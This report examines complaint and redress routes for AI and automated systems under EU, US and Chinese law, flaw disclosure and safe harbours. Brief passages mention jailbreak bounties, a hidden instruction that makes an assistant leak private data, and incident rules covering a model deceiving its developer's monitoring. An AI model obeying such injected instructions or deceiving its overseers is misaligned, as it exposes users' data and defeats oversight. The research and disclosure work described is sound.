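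The rate at which platforms reverse their own decisions after a complaint varies by period and by which platforms are counted. The blogger Maynard calculated from the platforms' published data that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Google reported 17.8 million complaints for Google Search in that period but did not disclose their outcomes.

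Most people never complain, so none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Reversals do set a minimum for that rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats them as errors the company has conceded. If a platform makes *N* decisions, reverses *R* of them, and a share *ε* of those reversals are mistaken, its error rate is at least (1 − *ε*)*R*/*N*. A platform that made 10 million decisions and reversed 120,000, with 5% of the reversals mistaken, would have an error rate of at least 1.14%. The paper warns that industry-wide totals cannot be used to check any single company.

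### What platforms do with the decisions

Users whose accounts are suspended get the least from the dispute bodies. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, and some claimed that suspensions for repeated violations fell outside Article 21, which the Appeals Centre disputes. The nurse would probably win by default, but she might still not get her account back.

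Platforms also give privacy as a reason for withholding content. By August 2025, YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre no content, and the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube said the centre had not set up the safeguards needed for sharing user data, Black Belt News Network reported. YouTube has since started sending content.

Compliance with the decisions differs widely between companies. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms followed User Rights' recommendations in 64.9% of cases. The rate approached 90% at TikTok and was around 13% at Meta's platforms. Two of the writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in its decisions being followed, but the counting method alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A platform has some excuse for ignoring a decision that was not based on the content, but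 less of one if the platform itself withheld that content.

*Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes how HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online violence, tested the system by using it. HateAid submitted 301 reports of illegal content between April 2024 and July 2025, then made 134 internal complaints and began 50 dispute proceedings. The platforms eventually removed only 57% of the reported content. Internal complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to Arimont's parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). The size of that fall is uncertain because there were so few complaints each year.

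Regulators can at least make complaining easier. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach the tools for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People who contest a moderation decision will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

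These changes do more to improve how Meta receives complaints than how it reviews them. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta appears to use automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate content. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that accepting Meta's promises did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the reporting rules.

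### Do these rules cover AI chatbots?

Articles 20 and 21 apply to "online platforms", which store users' content and make it public. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine therefore does not by itself give its users a right to a reasoned answer to their complaints or a right to take disputes to an outside body.

Parts of ChatGPT may still qualify. Users can build custom versions, called GPTs, and publish them in a catalogue. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that this makes the service a hybrid of search engine and platform. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the ordinary chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that the Commission may or may not designate it separately.

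OpenAI accepts that Article 20 of the EU Digital Services Act applies to some of what it does. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, the GPT catalogue, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. In the letter, OpenAI tells users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions", but doesn't specify for which services. Its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the contact point for EU users, along with a telephone number.

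Even full coverage would leave out most of the harm a chatbot can do, because people can contest only moderation decisions. The nurse could contest the removal of a GPT she had published, which is a decision about her content. A man who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice has no such decision to contest. Neither does the bookkeeper, since the hospital's hiring tool is not a platform.

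### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up an accessible complaint channel, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. If a service breaks the law, Article 18 also lets users report it to the authorities.

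The man with the wrong dose could use this channel, because it is open to complaints about what a model generates. If the provider finds that its model has produced illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. That remedy is more useful than restoring a single post, but the provider chooses its own response time, and the Measures create no independent body to review its answer.

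There is little public evidence on how often complainants succeed. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content. These figures measure enforcement and do not show how many complainants got redress. Chinese law also bans a lot of political speech, so a complaint channel that helps an injured patient can also help the state find content it wants to suppress.

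### Rights to contest or understand a decision

Data protection law is more useful than platform law to people who, like the bookkeeper, are judged by an AI system they never chose to use. Article 22 of the GDPR lets an organisation make significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

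The hospital sent the bookkeeper's rejection within the hour, which suggests that nobody read her application. If nobody did and the hospital is in the EU, she could explain her career break and ask for a person to reconsider her application. Like the right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, this right would probably not apply if a recruiter had seriously considered her application.

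The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve an automated recommendation. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might apply to a hospital whose recruiter approves whatever the hiring tool recommends. Complainants will still struggle to prove how much weight a recruiter gave the score, because the hospital holds the evidence.

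Article 86 of the AI Act covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, even if the decision is not fully automated. It applies if the affected person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle the person to a new decision, so if the bookkeeper learned that the tool had penalised her career break, she would still have to challenge the decision under another law. The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

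Under Colorado's AI law as passed in 2024, a company that used AI to refuse someone a job, a loan or another important service would have had to state the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed these duties from February to June 2026, under pressure to narrow or replace them. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what an applicant in Colorado can demand today.

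### The risks of testing without permission

A job applicant can report only her own result from an AI hiring tool, but a researcher could submit hundreds of fictional applications and show that the tool misreads career breaks. The researcher could then file a flaw report, which is a technical account of harmful or unintended behaviour in a deployed system. The testing might break the vendor's terms of service, which often forbid false accounts, automated queries, reverse engineering or attempts to get around safeguards.

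In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers. The risk of prosecution under the act for tests that break a website's terms has fallen. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court concluded that researchers who planned to use fictitious accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination would not violate the act merely by breaking the sites' terms. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, although a test for bias might not count as security research.

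Companies can still sue for breach of contract, and they can close an account without going to court. Midjourney banned the illustrator Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. For a researcher halfway through a study, losing access may matter more than a remote chance of a lawsuit.

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testing from such consequences. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments:

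- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would not suspend their accounts for such tests. To tell researchers from attackers, it could let universities or other independent organisations approve them in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

The second commitment is harder to keep because a researcher who tries to extract instructions for a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants to build one. Advance approval helps, but it could favour people at well-known institutions. An appeal is open to more people but comes after the research has stopped.

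Companies have usually protected and rewarded conventional security research first. When OpenAI opened its public bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, covered security failures such as a hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak private data, but Google directed reports of harmful answers to the product's feedback tools. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Only testers the companies had accepted were eligible.

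These programmes are useful for finding failures that the companies already consider serious. They give much less protection to someone who wants to test a chatbot for racial bias or a hiring tool for its treatment of carers, because a company that sets the scope can exclude findings that would embarrass it.

### Reporting a flaw

Over decades, the software security field has developed a procedure for handling flaws found by outsiders. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and allows it time for a fix, commonly 90 days, before publishing. A coordination centre can alert other vendors whose products share the flaw, and a public catalogue gives each confirmed vulnerability its own number.

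Researchers have used this procedure for AI. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. But AI flaws fit the procedure imperfectly:

| | Security bug | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Usually a way to gain access or data that the system should deny | Also bias, dangerous advice and other behaviour on which people disagree |
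| Reproducing it | The same steps usually work each time | It may appear in only some attempts |
| Repair | A patch can often remove the cause | Retraining or a filter may only make it rarer |
| Who else has it | Users of the same code | Possibly other companies' models with no shared code |

A company may reject a valid report because its employees cannot reproduce the flaw. If a flaw appears in 2% of attempts and an employee tries the prompt 20 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The employee would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance.

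*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting system adapted to these problems. Researchers would file a standard report that identified the system and version, described how to reproduce the flaw, and estimated how common and how severe it was. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour. A shared coordination centre would pass reports to every affected developer and to others who might need to act, such as companies that had built products on the model.

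This could fix the weakest part of the complaint process for the hospital's tool. The hospital might dismiss one report about career breaks as a matter for its recruiter. A coordination centre could send the same report, with the version number of the March update, to the vendor and to the other employers that use the tool. The system would still be voluntary, and a vendor that ignored the report would face no penalty under the proposal itself.

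### Self-judgment and floods of reports

The obvious objection to all these channels is that the company judges complaints against itself. The DSA figures show that platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions, so they do admit mistakes in large numbers when the correction is easy, such as restoring a video. But accepting that a hiring tool has mistreated thousands of applicants could mean retraining the model, rereading old applications and giving future plaintiffs evidence. Internal review is therefore likely to work worst for systematic faults, where an outside decision is most needed.

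An outside reviewer needs independence, evidence and some way to make the company act. Article 21 provides only independence, which explains the results at Meta. Requiring companies to hand over records by a deadline, and fining them for each failure, would probably help users more than certifying more dispute bodies.

Companies can fairly object that open channels attract bad reports. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, said that only about 5% of the security reports it received that year had identified a real vulnerability, and that about a fifth were worthless AI-generated text. The project stopped paying bounties in January 2026.

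A filter can reduce the work, but it will discard some good reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine, and a filter passes 90% of the genuine ones and 20% of the rest. Staff then read 235 reports (45 genuine and 190 not) instead of 1,000, but they miss five real flaws, perhaps including the most serious one. Staff could check a random sample of the rejected reports to see whether the filter is discarding too many genuine ones.

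Rules can also discourage abuse without closing the channel. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. For flaw reports, a standard form that requires a version number and reproducible steps makes careless reports harder to submit. That form would not suit the bookkeeper, who has only a rejection email and cannot know which version of the tool produced it.

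## Complaints made to public authorities

The bookkeeper could also complain to a public authority, which may have the power to demand records that the hospital and the vendor would not give her. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has used complaints in this way for decades, and some of its cases now concern automated systems.

### From drivers' complaints to a recall

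Drivers can report a suspected defect to NHTSA online, by telephone or by post. The agency posts every complaint on its website. Its technical staff review each one and consider how dangerous the fault is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles it could affect. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency does not need a set number of complaints to open an investigation. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within eight months. More serious cases move on to an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months. Manufacturers must answer the agency's information requests, and the agency can order a recall if they don't start one.

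In July 2023, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's 2023 Model 3 and Model Y after 12 complaints. Five drivers reported that they could not steer, and seven reported losing power steering, which made the wheel harder to turn. Investigators interviewed drivers, sent Tesla an information request and inspected a crashed car with the company. NHTSA reported that it had identified 2,388 complaints by February 2024. A breakdown in the same document, with a slightly lower total, lists 115 reports made to the agency and 2,176 made to Tesla, so the agency would have missed most of these reports if it had relied on the complaints it received directly.

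NHTSA then began an engineering analysis. In February 2025, Tesla recalled 376,241 cars (NHTSA, *Loss of Power Steering Assist*, 2025). Tesla had found that electrical stress on a circuit board could cut off power steering when a car came to a stop, and it fixed the problem with a remote software update. The agency closed its investigation in June 2026, almost three years after it began (Quartz, 2026). The engineering analysis alone took about 28 months, ten months longer than the target.

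Tesla told the agency that the recall was voluntary and not a response to the investigation, so the case does not prove that complaints caused the recall. But the investigation probably had some influence, because Tesla was answering the agency's questions about steering failures in the same cars at the time.

Few complaints lead to a formal investigation. Figures in NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* add up to 76,304 complaints, 38 new investigations and 1,008 recalls between April 2025 and March 2026, or about one investigation for every 2,000 complaints. Most recalls begin without an investigation, because manufacturers must report the safety defects they discover.

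Complaints about automatic emergency braking are a closer parallel to complaints about AI. Some Honda drivers reported that their cars had braked hard for no reason. NHTSA received 106 reports and Honda received 412, covering 475 separate incidents in total. Honda received about four reports for each one made to the agency, whereas Tesla had received about 19. Because this ratio varies, an authority cannot estimate the true number of incidents by multiplying its own complaints by a fixed figure.

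Car complaints also have advantages that AI complaints often lack. A driver usually notices when the steering fails, can identify the vehicle by its model and year, and knows who made it. The agency can find out how many of those vehicles are on the road. The bookkeeper doesn't know whether the hospital's hiring tool failed, which version it was, who made it, or how widely it is used.

### A database that asks companies to answer

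The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency set up after the 2008 financial crisis, forwards each complaint about a bank, lender or credit bureau to the company. The company generally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in harder cases. The CFPB then publishes most complaints in a searchable database, without the customer's name. Each entry lists the company, the problem and whether the company responded on time. Customers can choose to have their own description of what happened published too.

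Someone who complains to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a bank used an automated model to refuse them a loan could expect an answer from the bank. Federal law also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons. But the bureau does not usually decide who is right, and the bank can close the complaint by giving only an explanation. A car owner who complains to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration may receive no answer, but may benefit from a recall that fixes every affected car.

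The bureau received roughly three million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reports. In February 2025 its new leadership told staff to stop most work, and the administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to a long dispute in court. The complaint system kept running through 2025. Forwarding complaints takes few people because software does much of it, but the bureau needs investigators to act on patterns in the complaints.

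### The channels for AI complaints

Several laws now let people complain to an authority about AI. Their main features compare with the two American systems like this:

| Channel | Who can use it | What the complainant is owed | Power to demand evidence | What becomes public | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety | Anyone | No individual answer | Yes | Complaints and investigation files | Anyone can file a formal petition, and a refusal must give reasons |
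| US consumer finance | Customers | A response from the company | Yes, in an investigation | Most complaints and the type of response | None within the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Consideration of the complaint | Yes | No duty to publish | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build on another firm's general-purpose model | Examination of the complaint | Yes | No duty to publish | None in the Act |
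| GDPR, Article 77 | People whose data are involved | News of progress and the outcome | Yes | Varies by country | Court |
| Texas | Consumers | Nothing specific | Yes | No duty to publish | None in the law |
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Anyone | Nothing specific | No special power linked to public reports | A yearly summary | None in the laws |

Article 85 of the AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no special interest or legal standing. A carers' group could complain about the hiring tool in its own name, without first finding a rejected applicant. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance work, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but the article does not require it to investigate or give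 a reasoned decision.

The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises, including those in very large platforms. Complainants must give their names and describe the alleged breach. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the office gives them a reference number and tells them if the matter is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the case to a national authority.

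Most other complaints go to national authorities, which governments had to appoint by August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments were not final. Some governments may have made or finalized appointments since then.

The right to complain also took effect before many of the duties people would want to enforce. Until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027, a complaint about the hospital's tool would have little basis in the AI Act. People can already complain about practices the Act bans, or about a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI.

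Article 89 covers complaints from "downstream providers", companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model. If the hiring tool's developer had built the tool on such a model, the developer could complain that the model's supplier had not provided the required documentation. It would have to explain why it qualified as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after closing a case and that the accused company can see the file in order to defend itself. A small developer may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace. The European Commission's *AI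 Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider.

The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights, but only over the use of their personal data. Under Article 77, they can complain to the authority where they live, work or think the breach happened. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome. Complainants can go to court if they hear nothing for three months or want to challenge the authority's decision. If the hospital were in the EU and had rejected the bookkeeper without any human involvement, she could complain that it had ignored her right to contest the decision.

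Texas has required its Attorney General to offer an online complaint form since its AI law took effect in January 2026. As in the car safety system, a complaint allows the Attorney General to demand information, here about the AI system's purpose, training data, performance and known limitations. However, companies get 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, and the law prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional. The law's definition of a consumer also excludes people acting in an employment context, which would probably rule out the bookkeeper.

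The California and Illinois laws on frontier developers let members of the public report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. California's law and the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed require officials to review developers' reports but only permit them to review reports from the public. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and plan to publish yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and by January 2029 in Illinois.

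A member of the public must also explain why an event qualifies as a critical incident. A user may see a chatbot give dangerous advice but would rarely know that it had deceived its developer's monitoring system. These channels will probably be more useful to researchers and journalists than to most users.

### What happened to complaints about ChatGPT

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story in which he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority under Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets a non-profit organisation represent an individual.

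noyb argued in its complaint that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. By then, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the internet when users asked who someone was, and the chatbot had stopped repeating the murder story. noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model and that Holmen had no way to check.

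The law on such cases is unsettled. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a false output counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The output about Holmen looks factual on this test because it mixed invented crimes with real details of his life.

Norway's authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads on OpenAI because the company's main European base is in Ireland. The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, according to noyb's log. An earlier complaint, which noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, also went to the DPC. It concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth, which OpenAI had told noyb it could block in some answers but could not correct. The DPC assigned the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI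 OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in December 2025.

Italy's data protection authority opened its own case after media reports about ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

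The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2024. It concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

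The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Italian authority should therefore have transferred the case to Ireland, even though the alleged breaches happened before that recognition. The Irish regulator may now examine the same allegations.

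The temporary order of 2023 changed ChatGPT within a month, while the fine produced no lasting penalty after three years. Companies reasonably want to deal with one lead authority instead of 27. But the transfer rule also lets a company move a nearly finished case to another country by setting up an office there.

It also concentrates work in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, of which only 208 were cross-border complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. An EU regulation due to apply from April 2027 generally limits cross-border investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

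### Why people rarely complain about hidden systems

Holmen had a copy of the false output, knew which system had produced it and had a specialist group to take up his case. Few people rejected by a hiring or lending tool have these advantages.

Suppose the hospital's tool wrongly rejects 200 people because of career breaks. If 10% of them know that a tool was used, 50% of those suspect an error, and 20% of those who suspect an error know whom to tell and do so, the authority receives two complaints. New York City received very few complaints about hiring tools and misrouted many test calls, so it probably had problems at several of these steps.

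A duty to notify applicants might raise *k* to 80%, which would increase complaints from two to 16. A single well-known place to complain might raise *w* to 50%, but without the notice that would produce only five complaints. Both measures together would produce 40. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a complaint office has little effect if companies can hide their tools.

The most useful notice would list the tool, its vendor and where to complain. It should arrive with the rejection, when applicants have a reason to read it. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. That should raise *k*, but applicants will still struggle to tell an error from an ordinary rejection.

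With a single entry point, complainants would not need to know how governments divide the work. If the bookkeeper lived in the EU, she might need the data protection authority, an equality body or the national market surveillance authority. If the tool ran on its developer's own general-purpose model, the AI Office might be responsible instead, but she could not know which model it used. Whoever receives her complaint should have to forward it to the right authority and tell her where it went. A shared website that only listed the authorities would still leave her to work out which one to contact.

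Organisations can help people recognise errors, which is the hardest step. One rejection proves little, but a carers' group that collected 30 rejections from similarly qualified people with career breaks could show a pattern. Such groups will still choose cases that fit their aims and attract attention, so their complaints are not a representative sample of the harm.

AI chatbots have made complaints much easier to write. New cases at Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose by 45% in 2025, and the commission says many complainants used AI. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that its commissioners want people to "submit something short and to the point". The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before. Agence Europe, in *European Data Protection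 Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, links the rise to AI tools and says most of these complaints were inadmissible.

These floods are consistent with the shortage of complaints about hidden systems, because a chatbot can help someone write a complaint and find an authority but cannot tell the bookkeeper which software rejected her. Chatbots may therefore mostly increase complaints about harms that people can already see. Authorities also can't just cap the number of complaints from each person. In January 2025, in a case about an Austrian who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority may not refuse complaints as excessive because of their number alone. The authority must show that the person intended to abuse the system.

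### Using clusters of complaints to trigger audits

An authority can look for unusual clusters instead of investigating every complaint. Suppose it monitors 500 hiring tools, each of which normally attracts an average of two complaints a month. If complaints arrive independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of receiving at least *k* in a month is:

1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*i* / *i*!, where *i* runs from 0 to *k* − 1

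Now suppose that a faulty update triples one tool's complaints to an average of six a month:

| Complaints in a month that trigger a check | Expected false alarms a year, across 500 tools | Chance of noticing the faulty tool in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 316 | 71% |
| 7 | 27 | 39% |

With the higher threshold, the authority would still have a 78% chance of noticing the faulty tool within three months. The lower threshold works faster but would be far too expensive if every alarm led to a full audit. The authority could instead respond to each alarm by requesting the employer's selection records from before and after the last update, and order an audit only if those records showed a problem. NHTSA similarly asks manufacturers for the complaints they have received before it starts an engineering analysis.

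A fixed number of complaints should not be the only trigger for an audit. Twelve complaints were enough for the Tesla investigation because a driver who cannot steer may crash, but the same number about a slow application form would not justify an audit. A news story or a group using the same chatbot can also produce dozens of complaints in a week, so staff should check whether they describe separate incidents.

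A fair objection to auditing the tools with the most complaints first is that it favours people who are more likely to complain. Suppose one tool harms 100 office workers, of whom 10% complain, and another harms 300 cleaners, of whom 2% complain. The authority receives ten complaints about the first tool and six about the second, so it would first audit the tool that harms fewer people. Telephone help, translation and letting unions complain on workers' behalf could narrow the gap in complaint rates, but the authority would not know how much of it remained.

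An authority could test whether complaints are a good guide to serious faults by choosing some audits at random. If it can afford 20 audits a year, it might choose 14 from complaints and six by lottery from all the tools in use. Six audits are too few for a firm conclusion in one year, but after several years the authority could compare how often each method finds a serious fault. If the random audits find them almost as often, complaints are a poor guide, and the authority should choose more of its audits at random. The lottery requires a list of the tools in use, which New York City, for example, does not have.
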